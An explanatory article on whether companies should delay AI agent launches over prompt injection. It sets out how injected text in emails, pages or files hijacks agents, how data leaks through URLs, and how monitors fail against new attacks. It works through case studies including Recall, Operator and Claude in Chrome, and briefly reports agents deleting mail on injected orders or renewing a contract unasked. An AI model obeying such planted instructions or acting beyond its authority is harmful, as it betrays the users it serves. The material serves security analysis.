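# Delaying AI product releases to fix security vulnerabilities such as prompt injection

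## What prompt injection is and what delaying a release can mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker writes text that the system should treat as data but instead follows as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts that text in a web page, email, file or code repository that the system reads while working for someone else. The danger is greatest in products that act for their users as well as answering them. Agentic browsers read pages, click, type and navigate, while coding agents read a software project, edit its files and run commands. Nobody has found a complete fix, but developers have released such products anyway, some widely and some in stages. People who work on their security disagree about when the flaw justifies holding back or narrowing a launch.

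### One email in an inbox

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the morning's ten unread emails. Nine are ordinary, but the tenth comes from a stranger and includes a line asking any AI assistant that processes it to forward the office party seating plan to an outside address.

The agent's software first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of all ten emails into one long text for the model. The model then generates a continuation of that text, which is usually just a summary. But the developer has also given the model tools, which it uses by writing a request in a set format. The stranger's line makes the model more likely to write one request to find the seating plan and another to email it. The software is designed to carry out the model's requests, so it finds the file and sends it from the user's own account. The user receives a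 summary of the ten emails, perhaps with no sign that anything else happened.

The attacker needed only an email address, and didn't have to break a password or touch any of the user's devices. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) includes a similar example that involves bank statements instead of a seating plan, in which a user too busy to deal with the night's email leaves the replies to an agent.

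The same attack can succeed once and fail the next time because an LLM's output varies. Developers therefore track an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the system do what the attacker wants. Attacks have also become subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early ones as simple as a direct instruction to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. Newer models are less vulnerable to those, and the most effective recent attacks resemble scams aimed at office workers, with the harmful request placed among routine tasks in a plausible message. A filter that screens incoming text then has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it.

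### Why no single patch removes it

The open-source developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language a website uses to send commands to its database. On a badly written site, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a form field and the database will run it. The well-understood remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the site's command and the visitor's text separately so that the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

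*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that an LLM handles everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing inside the model marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on. An ordinary bug is a mistake in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines stops the attack for everyone who updates. Prompt injection instead exploits the model's ability to follow plain-language instructions, which is what customers pay for.

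Developers can still make the attack harder. They train models to give the developer's instructions priority, mark untrusted text as untrusted, and run detectors on incoming text. David C's objection is that these measures all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. Blocking known phrases is the weakest defence, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In the classic "confused deputy" flaw, a program with high privileges is made to act for someone who has none, and engineers can usually repair it. With an LLM, he argues, they can only reduce how often this happens and how much damage follows, so a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for an LLM. Six months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault,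 2026) reported the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the company Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, a group that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

Yet vendors regularly announce fixes for prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists seventeen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Willison notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. The underlying model remained as vulnerable to injected instructions as before. So "fixed" can mean that the developer has blocked one route, or that the system no longer confuses data with instructions. A developer who delays a launch to block one route can expect to ship within weeks or months, but nobody can say when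 the second kind of fix will be ready.

### The three conditions

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the three things an agent needs before an attacker can use it to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (exfiltration). The email agent has all three, since it can open the user's files, read messages from strangers, and send mail. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft.

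Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the list into a design rule. Under it, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three properties in a session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta widened the third property to cover any change the agent can make, as well as any message it can send, so the rule also applies to agents that delete files or spend money. For an email assistant much like the one above, Meta describes three ways to follow the rule. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful. For example, one that ignores strangers is of little use to anyone whose work arrives from them. Meta concedes that some of the most sought-after uses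 will not fit the rule cleanly.

The third condition is also harder to remove than it looks, because an agent can leak data without an email tool. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry information. If an attacker gets an agent to load an address with the user's secret added to the end, the secret appears in the attacker's server logs. Loading an image is enough, and the user may see nothing. A list of trusted sites helps only partly, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI chose to let ChatGPT load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, had already found that exact address on the public web. For other addresses, the agent must try another site or show the user a warning.

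Measures of this kind are forms of containment, which limits what a hijacked agent can reach or send even when the model is fooled. Browsers have long used containment. Under the same-origin policy, one website cannot read or act on another's content, so a malicious page in one tab cannot take money from a bank account open in another. An agent that works across all of a user's logged-in sites undoes that protection. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's attempt to restore it by restricting the agent to sites relevant to the task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. Google began with a simpler version that tracked a single set of sites, saying it needed to see how the limits affected people's real tasks before it could strike the right balance.

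None of these measures guarantees security. Fogel called the trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful ways to limit damage, but said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties present. Meta acknowledges that human approval can also fail, because people click "yes" without reading.

### What "delay" can refer to

When a company is said to have delayed an AI product over security, it may have made any of several quite different decisions.

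The simplest kind of delay is to hold the whole launch, so that nobody outside the company gets the product until it meets some standard. For prompt injection, it is hard to name a standard that the product could ever meet.

A developer can instead ship the product without the risky feature. By December 2025 Google had launched its Gemini assistant in Chrome, while the abilities that let it act on web pages existed only as a preview. A milder option is to include the feature but limit what it can access or do. OpenAI's agentic browser, ChatGPT Atlas, offers a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts. The agent also pauses for confirmation before a purchase, and on sensitive sites it stops if the user looks away from the tab. Logged-out mode removes much of the private data from the trifecta, and the pauses give a person a chance to stop data from being sent out.

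The developer can also limit who uses the product. Software companies have long released in stages, and AI companies often begin with a research preview, an early version labeled as unfinished and usually offered to a limited group. General availability, the release of the finished product to all intended customers, comes later. The preview may have the same flaw as the finished product, but it usually exposes fewer people, and they have been told that the product is unfinished.

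A company can also delay a feature in effect by leaving it off by default. Anyone can turn it on, but most people never change the setting, so a change to the default can matter more than the launch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that lets it proceed with fewer requests for the user's approval. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic made this mode the default on three of its subscription plans in 2026.

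The last form of delay is for a developer to withdraw a product or feature after launch. This works badly against theft, because switching off the agent does not recover stolen documents.

### What the debate borrows from ordinary software

Software teams routinely decide whether a bug should stop a release, and the debate over delaying AI products draws on their practices. One example is *Release Blockers*, the rulebook for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Chromium ships each version through the dev, beta and stable channels in turn, and most people use stable. Engineers grade a bug by severity (how badly it hurts a user who meets it) and by prevalence (how many users will meet it). A high-severity bug that affects fewer than 5% of users blocks only the stable release. A critical bug, such as one that leaks user data, blocks all three channels, however rare it is. A bug in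 a feature that is off by default should never hold up a release, since the team can simply disable the feature. For bugs that do block a release, the team should first consider removing the change that caused them.

These rules fit prompt injection awkwardly. Microsoft rates the attack Critical, its top rating, when an outsider can use it to take another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name without a single click. It rates the attack Important, one level lower, when the victim has to click something. A team that combined that rating with Chromium's rule and applied both to the whole class of attack would never ship an agent that meets the three conditions, yet a release-blocking bug is supposed to be something the team can fix or remove. Prevalence is also a poor guide, because it measures how many people will encounter a fault by accident, whereas an attacker looks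 for the fault and chooses the victims.

The other borrowed practice is coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor repairs it, and the details become public after the repair or after an agreed period. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives the standard period as up to 90 days, a figure that Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, made popular. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on November 13 that Project Zero will shorten the time between report and publication to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. It has already dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for a patch to reach users. Her reasons are that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and can turn a published patch into a working attack almost at once.

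The effect of a disclosure deadline depends on when it starts. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, the project hides serious security bugs at first and opens them to the public within about 14 weeks of the fix. Project Zero counts from the day of the report and, with few exceptions, publishes whether or not the vendor has fixed the bug. If a vendor cannot fix a flaw, Chromium's 14-week period never begins, but Project Zero's deadline still expires on schedule. Developers have publicly acknowledged prompt injection as a class of vulnerability and have not yet fixed it, so a disclosure deadline can apply only to particular routes into particular products that are still secret.

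### Two reasons to hold something back

Prompt injection is one way outsiders can turn an AI product against its own user. News reports often merge this risk with the worry that the model itself is dangerous, for example because it could help someone build a weapon or because it does things nobody asked for.

Vendors' own rules separate prompt injection from harmful or strange output. Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains, and handles harmful content, such as information useful for chemical weapons, under a separate heading with no severity ratings. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* describes a similar distinction. Users can report a strange or offensive answer from the browser's AI through the feedback button, but Google treats it as a security bug when a web page makes the AI take an action the user never requested. Willison distinguishes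 jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and talks a chatbot into breaking its own rules, from indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the whole subject as a problem of chatbots saying embarrassing things.

Disobedience is easier to mistake for hijacking, because the two can look alike from outside. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of each. In the hijacking example, a coding agent sent to fix a small bug reads a file in the code repository that contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. In the disobedience example, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription it depends on is about to lapse and tries to renew it, which would commit the company to a contract. An approval step that the agent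 cannot skip would stop both.

If a model could help build a weapon, its developer has reason to keep it from everyone, because one malicious customer is enough to cause harm. But if the problem is prompt injection, the developer may be able to release the same model immediately as a chatbot that can't read an inbox or send anything, and delay only the agent.

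## The case for holding a launch until the flaw is contained

A developer who delays only the agent still has to decide how good its defences must be before launch. The strictest standard comes from security engineering. A spam filter that catches 99% of junk mail works well because the rest is only a nuisance, but an attacker trying to steal data can look for the 1% that gets through and then send nothing else. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since a motivated attacker will find any way past the guardrails, however obscure.

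### Why 99% is not enough

If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n. That comes to 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 460, and 460 emails cost almost nothing to send. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats a failed message will mostly fail again, but someone who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the formula predicts. A wording that works on one user may also well work on thousands.

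Willison was replying to Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who had described the training, guardrails and detection systems that protect ChatGPT Atlas. Stuckey expected adversaries to spend "significant time and resources" trying to get past them. Willison argues that this is why guardrails can't be a credible solution. He worries that talk of "defense in depth" creates a false sense of security, because extra layers make attacks harder but some attackers will still succeed. He also thinks it's unfair to make users decide when the agent is safe to use with their accounts. When he tried Atlas on GitHub and a banking site, the feature meant to pause the agent when he looked away didn't seem to turn on for either site.

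There are reasons to doubt that more training would close the gap. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a passage that Willison quotes, argue that each proposed repair gives the attacker something new to exploit. If the developer puts special markers around untrusted text, the attacker can include the markers too. If the model ranks instructions by authority, the attacker can claim the highest rank. A second model that checks the first can also be fooled. Memory makes the problem worse, because an agent that summarises its past work can copy the injected text into the summary, and wiping the memory also deletes everything useful in it.

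If nobody can promise that the agent won't be fooled, the developer has to limit what a fooled agent can do before releasing it to the public. Willison doesn't go quite that far in his post. He remains sceptical of browser agents as a category but doesn't ask OpenAI to withdraw Atlas. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was blunter in 2026, after his team found that four of seven agentic browsers opened ways around the same-origin policy. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," he said. He added that even a fairly savvy user shouldn't trust an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank logins, though the products "may get there in time".

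Attackers usually need skill to find a browser bug, but anyone can attempt prompt injection in plain English. This difference weakens the objection that the 99% standard, taken literally, would keep almost all software off the market because even ordinary browsers ship with undiscovered bugs. People fall for scam emails too, but Kohlbrenner says agents still fall for tricks that human users wouldn't. Willison would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it.

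### Recall: a launch held for ten months

The best-documented case of a company delaying an AI product over security is Microsoft's Recall, although it did not involve prompt injection. Recall takes snapshots of a Windows PC's screen every few seconds and uses AI on the machine to make everything in them searchable. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as the main feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were due on sale on 18 June. Recall was to be on by default, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Delaying Recall Feature to Improve Security*.

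Microsoft offered reassurance by noting that the snapshots never left the computer. Researchers pointed out that criminals already have plenty of malware for copying files off other people's computers, and that Recall would collect the most valuable material in one place. In a test relayed by Willison (2024), Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who once worked for Microsoft, ran off-the-shelf malware of this kind on a machine running Recall. Microsoft's own security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the Recall data had been stolen. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the contents of Recall's unencrypted database. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar*, accused Microsoft of "incorporating spyware into Windows, turned on by default".

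Microsoft gave way in two steps. On 7 June 2024, it promised in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to encrypt the search index, and to decrypt snapshots only after the user signed in with Windows Hello, which recognises a face, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June, five days before the launch, Microsoft pulled Recall from the new PCs and said it would go first to volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme. The computers went on sale without Recall, which ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* called their flagship feature.

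The rebuilt version went well beyond the June promises. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), published that September, describes an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. Recall now stores and searches snapshots inside it, encrypts each one with its own key, and ties those keys to a security chip and the user's Windows Hello identity. Access expires after a set time. A filter for passwords and card numbers is on by default, and users can remove Recall. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president who led the work, told SecurityWeek that the company had "never built anything on the client side this significant".

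Recall became generally available on Copilot+ PCs on 25 April 2025, ten months late and still labelled a preview. Customers in the European Economic Area would have to wait until later that year, according to a footnote in Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). Some organizations still rejected it. Eleven days before the release, the University of Pennsylvania's security office had called Recall's risks "substantial and unacceptable" and urged administrators to disable it, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026). In May the messaging app Signal blocked Recall, according to Schneier's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025).

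Hagenah re-examined Recall in 2026. He found the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid", but the enclave has to pass decrypted snapshots to an ordinary program that displays them and has little protection. Malware running under the user's own account can get inside that program and copy the data passing through it once the user has signed in. The malware can also make the genuine Windows sign-in box appear, so it doesn't have to wait, according to Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026).

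He reported this to Microsoft on 6 March. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that the company closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour fell within Recall's documented design. Microsoft has a point, because its 2024 description had placed the display program outside the enclave and labelled it untrusted. Windows deliberately lets programs run by the same user interact, and a complete fix would probably mean overhauling the system's foundations, as PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* observed. But the same 2024 description had said that the time limit on access would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is roughly what Hagenah's tool does. He also reported accessing some screenshots with no sign-in at all, which is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that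 snapshots are available only after the user authenticates.

The delay did change the product, though Microsoft had already promised some of the improvement. In the version it announced in May, malware could have copied months of someone's screen history from an unencrypted database, on machines whose owners had never asked for the feature. Microsoft had promised to fix both faults by the original launch date. In the ten months after that date, it mainly added the enclave. The stored history was still not safe from malware already running on the machine, which was the original complaint.

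### OpenAI's first computer-using agent

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The company warned developers about prompt injection but left them to do most of the containment. As summarised in *Why OpenAI is Delaying AI Agents* (meshkatshb, 2025), its guidelines were to run the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one) with minimal privileges, keep sensitive data away from it, and let it visit only approved sites.

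In January 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that prompt injection was why OpenAI hadn't released a similar agent it had been working on. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* recounts the report's example of an agent that lands on a malicious site while shopping for its user and follows instructions there to log into the user's email and steal a card number. An OpenAI employee told The Information that an agent in control of a computer faces more such attacks than a chatbot and does more damage when one succeeds. Some OpenAI staff were surprised by what they saw as Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, complained publicly that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for a release like Anthropic's.

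This is weaker evidence of a delay than the Recall case. The account comes from employees of a company that was behind a rival, and it presents their lateness favourably. The dates also make a delay hard to confirm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), Bloomberg had already reported in November that OpenAI's executives were planning a January release, and the agent, Operator, came out on 23 January. If security pushed the date back, it probably did so before November, and neither article gives an earlier target date for comparison.

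Operator launched with considerable protection, which OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes in detail. OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. With no defences, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Written warnings in its instructions reduced that to 47%, and the full set of defences built into the model reduced it to 23%. OpenAI's reviewers judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning, and a separate monitor, which watches the screen and pauses the agent when it suspects an attack, caught it.

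The monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks in a second test, or 99%, a score Willison would later call a failing grade. It raised few false alarms, stopping the agent on about one harmless screen in 300. But OpenAI had to update the monitor to raise its catch rate from 79% to 99% after testers found new attacks in a single session. OpenAI did this within a day, which is impressive, but 79% is probably the better guide to how the monitor would do against a new attack.

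Other safeguards applied whether or not the monitor detected anything. Operator was meant to ask the user before sending an email or completing a purchase, and in tests it did so in 92% of the cases where it should have. It was also trained to refuse banking transactions, and did so 94% of the time. On email sites, it paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview to a limited group.

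On launch day, Willison expected new attacks to succeed once the rest of the world could try OpenAI's agent. A security researcher then paid $200 for a month's access and showed in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* that the agent could give away a user's data. However long OpenAI had taken, it had not contained the flaw by the standard its employees seemed to apply to Anthropic.

### What would count as contained

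Containment could mean a test score, such as an attack success rate below some threshold, or a limit on the agent's reach that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Scores are easy to compare, but they cover only the attacks in the test, and by the 99% argument any threshold above zero would be too high. For limiting the agent's reach, a checklist for coding agents relayed by Willison (2026) recommends running the agent in a sandbox or virtual machine, restricting its network access, monitoring it, and keeping passwords and cloud credentials where it cannot read them.

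A developer can meet that second standard today for some products. Willison calls Atlas's logged-out mode "very smart" and regularly has coding agents use a browser that isn't logged into his accounts, but he writes that "things get scary" in logged-in mode. Kohlbrenner's warning is also about browsers that hold a user's credentials. Under the most defensible form of this position, then, a developer could release an agent that works without the user's accounts but would hold back one that uses them.

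It would also change how one judges Anthropic's 2024 release. Anthropic recommended running the agent in a virtual machine with no private data in it, which is real containment and arguably stronger than anything in Operator. But the agent would run just as well for a developer who ignored the advice. An advocate of holding the launch would want the AI company to build the limits into the product, so that they also protect careless customers.

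### Who would certify it

In both launches, the company judged its own work. Microsoft had an internal team attack Recall for months and hired an outside security firm that it didn't name. When Hagenah reported the weakness in the display program, Microsoft decided whether it counted as a vulnerability. OpenAI recruited testers from twenty countries but asked them to avoid causing real harm, and acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases. It also noted that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI".

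Outsiders can test a product once it is public, but the vendor doesn't have to listen. When the University of Washington team sent its findings to the makers of the seven browsers, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply, and Google, Microsoft and Brave had useful exchanges with the team. Holding launches until the flaw is contained therefore requires an examiner who has access before release and no stake in the launch date. Neither Recall nor Operator had such an examiner with the power to stop the launch.

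Even a good examiner would need a specification to test against. For example, an examiner could certify that Recall's enclave works as described, and Hagenah would agree, while the screenshots still leak through the program next to it.

### What users lose by waiting, and what the time buys

The people who waited for Recall don't seem to have lost much. Microsoft claimed that the feature could cut the time needed to find and reopen a PowerPoint file by up to 70%, but that figure came from tests it had commissioned, which compared Recall with searching by hand on Windows 10. Windows Central's sources, quoted in Overclock3D's *We win?*, said in January 2026 that Microsoft believed the current version had failed. GeekWire reported that fewer than a tenth of Windows 11 PCs could run it that spring. The ten-month delay probably hurt Microsoft more than its customers, since it had built a product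 line around the feature.

Users would also have lost little from a short delay to Operator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that agents might join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Palazzolo and Muppidi called this overly optimistic a year later in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*. But this argument for delay weakens as agents improve, because users lose more when a more useful product is held back. The limits themselves also make products less useful. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser in the University of Washington's study, could also do the least, and the researchers saw no clear way to fix the others without removing some of their abilities.

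How much a developer can fix during a delay depends on the flaw. The worst problem with Recall as announced was that malware could simply read its database. Microsoft's engineers knew how to encrypt the database, and the company had promised to do so even before it postponed the launch. The delay gave them time to isolate it as well. The remaining weakness comes from how Windows works, and another ten months might not have helped. In October 2026 Microsoft was testing a different approach, which TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes as an optional app called Context Vault. Users choose what to put in it, and nothing takes screenshots in the background. That leaves malware with less to steal, but it removes the automatic memory that was Recall's selling point.

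It is hard to tell whether Operator's reported delay changed anything besides the launch date, because OpenAI hasn't said which of the product's substantial defences it added as a result of the delay. The product's next model gives some idea of how much further work on the model helped. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* reports that susceptibility on the same test of prompt injection scenarios fell from 23% to 20%, with the monitor unchanged.

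## The case for releasing in stages

Advocates of staged release doubt that more internal testing would teach a developer what it most needs to know, because testers can try only the attacks and customer requests they think of. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) argues that internal tests of a browser extension can't reproduce what people really ask for, which sites they visit or how malicious content appears there, and that attackers keep inventing new methods. Advocates therefore want a small group of people who know the risks to use the product first. The developer would then fix what goes wrong and let in more people as the defences improve.

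Starting with a small group also limits the harm, but it makes the pilot less informative because criminals have little reason to write attacks for a product with 1,000 users. The developer can learn a lot about users' habits, such as which sites they open and which warnings they ignore, but may see few real attacks until the product is more popular and an attack can harm more people.

### Claude for Chrome's first thousand users

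On 26 August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to Max, then its top plan for individuals, an extension called Claude for Chrome (later Claude in Chrome), which lets Claude act in the user's browser. Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude doing this and whose work wasn't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. Users chose which sites Claude could enter, and Claude asked before making purchases, publishing anything or sharing personal data. The extension blocked financial, adult and piracy sites.

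Anthropic also published its test results. It ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all in an experimental "autonomous mode" in which Claude asks for approval much less often. Without mitigations, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted them. With mitigations, which included clearer standing instructions and blocks on risky sites, the success rate fell to 11.2%.

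The testers also tried four types of browser-specific attack, including instructions hidden in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. The new mitigations reduced these attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had designed some of the mitigations specifically for these attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the extension would handle an attack nobody had thought of.

### Was 11.2% low enough to start?

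Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" on the day of the launch. He had trouble imagining how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He thought the project was probably doomed, but he gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks and called its approach the most open-eyed he had seen.

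Anthropic went ahead partly because it considered browser agents inevitable, since so much work happens in browsers, and other companies' agents were already appearing. It expected to use what it learned from the pilot to train its models and detectors, and to share the lessons with developers building their own agents on Claude. It also noted that 11.2% was better than the rate for its existing computer-use feature. That is a weak standard, because some OpenAI staff had considered that feature's 2024 release "laissez faire".

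The two sides were partly talking about different things. The 11.2% is the chance that an attack works once Claude encounters it, in a mode that Anthropic didn't recommend. Most web pages contain no attack, and in the default mode Claude would ask for permission before many of the harmful actions. Among 1,000 warned volunteers, even a catastrophic failure rate would probably produce very few victims. Willison's objection is much stronger against the wide release that the pilot was meant to prepare for. If the rate could never fall far enough for that release, the volunteers were taking a risk for nothing.

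### How access widened

Anthropic promised to expand access gradually as it developed stronger safety measures. Before a wider release, it wanted to learn how to get attack rates "much closer to zero". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list four expansions over the next four months.

| Date in 2025 | Who had access | Some of the new abilities | Attack rate announced at that step |
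|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2% |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue while the user is in another tab | None |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs at once | None |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and whole plans carried out after one approval | 1.4% with the best model |
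| 18 December | All paid plans | Workflows that Claude learns by watching, and a link to Claude Code | None |

The pilot grew tenfold in its first three weeks, before Anthropic had announced any new measurement. The product also changed at every step. By late November, a user could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it all out unattended, so more people were using an agent that did more without asking.

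The November figures came from a harder test. Anthropic used an automated adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, and gave it 100 attempts in each test environment. With the August safeguards, 7.6% to 11.1% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. With the improved safeguards, the rate fell to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, then the newest model, and to about 2% for two older ones. The highest rate was 2.4%, for Haiku 4.5, a faster model that Anthropic had made the extension's default in October.

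The new safeguards helped more than the new model did. Without safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 reduced the rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and adding the new safeguards reduced it to 2.0%.

These rates are per attempt. An attacker with 100 independent tries, each with a 1.4% chance of success, would get through at least once about 76% of the time, by the same formula as for a 99% defence. Anthropic didn't publish the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts worked, although that would be a better guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

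Anthropic said the improvements had "informed our decision" to expand access, and conceded that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk. It published no numerical threshold for expanding, before or after the test. A fall from around 11% to 1.4% fits "much closer to zero", but a fall to 4% might too, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have waited at 4%.

The defences improved a great deal during the pilot, and the pilot may have helped, but it's also unclear how much. Anthropic attributed the progress to training Claude on simulated web pages, better classifiers (separate models that scan incoming content for attacks) and testing by expert attackers. It could have done much of this without outside users. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later listed real-world monitoring as one source of the attacks it trains on, alongside its own automated attackers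 and outside testers, but gave no breakdown.

### From half a million users to twelve million

Once every paying customer could install the extension, the number of users grew far faster than the attack rate had fallen. Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing showed 500,000 users soon after.

Suppose one user in 10,000 meets an attack each month, leaving aside the approval requests that would stop some attacks. With 1,000 users and a success rate of 11.2%, about 0.01 attacks would succeed each month, or one every seven years. With 500,000 users and a rate of 1.4%, about 0.7 would succeed each month, more than sixty times as many. Each user's risk would be an eighth as high, which is what matters to someone installing the extension, but a company deciding whether to offer it to everyone should also care about the total. The real total would probably grow faster than in this example, because a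 popular product gives attackers more reason to target it.

Outside researchers soon found problems that the published rates didn't cover. On 27 December 2025, nine days after the last expansion, Koi Security reported a flaw that let any website send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. According to The Hacker News (2026), the victim only had to visit a page. The extension trusted too many of Anthropic's own web addresses, and one of those hosted a vulnerable component from another company. Anthropic patched the extension to trust a single address.

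In April 2026 another security firm, LayerX, found that any browser extension, even one without special permissions, could give Claude instructions. LayerX used this to share private files and send emails in the user's name. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension* reported that Anthropic issued a fix on 6 May, which LayerX called partial because the firm could still take over the agent in some situations.

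The company Manifold Security then found that a malicious extension could still start certain preset tasks, including one that reads the user's email. By default the user had to approve the task first, but it ran silently for anyone who had switched approvals off. Manifold reported this on 21 May. The Hacker News (2026) examined the current version in July, eight releases later, and found the flaw still there. Anthropic had closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, which "remains open pending a complete fix".

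All three are faults in the extension's ordinary code, and Manifold's attack worked the same way whichever Claude model the user had chosen. Anthropic's attack rates measure how often text on a page misleads Claude, so they could have reached zero without revealing any of these faults. Security professionals found the faults by looking for weaknesses. A thousand ordinary subscribers booking meetings and filing expenses would probably not have noticed them.

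Staged release is supposed to let a developer stop or scale back a rollout when something goes wrong. Anthropic narrowed the requests other extensions could send to Claude, but it kept the product open to every paid subscriber while the flaw remained. Anthropic's *Claude*, the extension's Web Store listing, showed 9 million users with the version released in early June and 12 million with the version of 28 July.

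In August 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available on all paid plans. It also let Claude approve its own actions when a classifier rated them safe and consistent with the user's request. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists this automatic approval as the default in the new side panel. A year earlier, Anthropic had tested an autonomous mode but hadn't recommended it. The extension also no longer blocks financial sites and instead asks the user's permission to enter them.

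### Brave's minimum requirements

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, spent months reporting flaws in rival agentic browsers before releasing its own AI browsing feature. When Brave announced the feature in December 2025, it was available only in Nightly, the browser's test build (Privacy Guides, *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature*, 2025). Brave called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" and described protections it considered "minimally necessary" even for early testers.

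Brave's most important safeguard is a separate browser profile. When a user turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a new profile with its own cookies, logins and stored data. Even a successful prompt injection can't make the agent open the user's usual email account, because the agent isn't logged in there. The agent also can't open the browser's settings, unencrypted sites, the extension store or sites already flagged as dangerous. Brave's ordinary assistant, Leo, may suggest AI browsing but can't start it without the user's consent.

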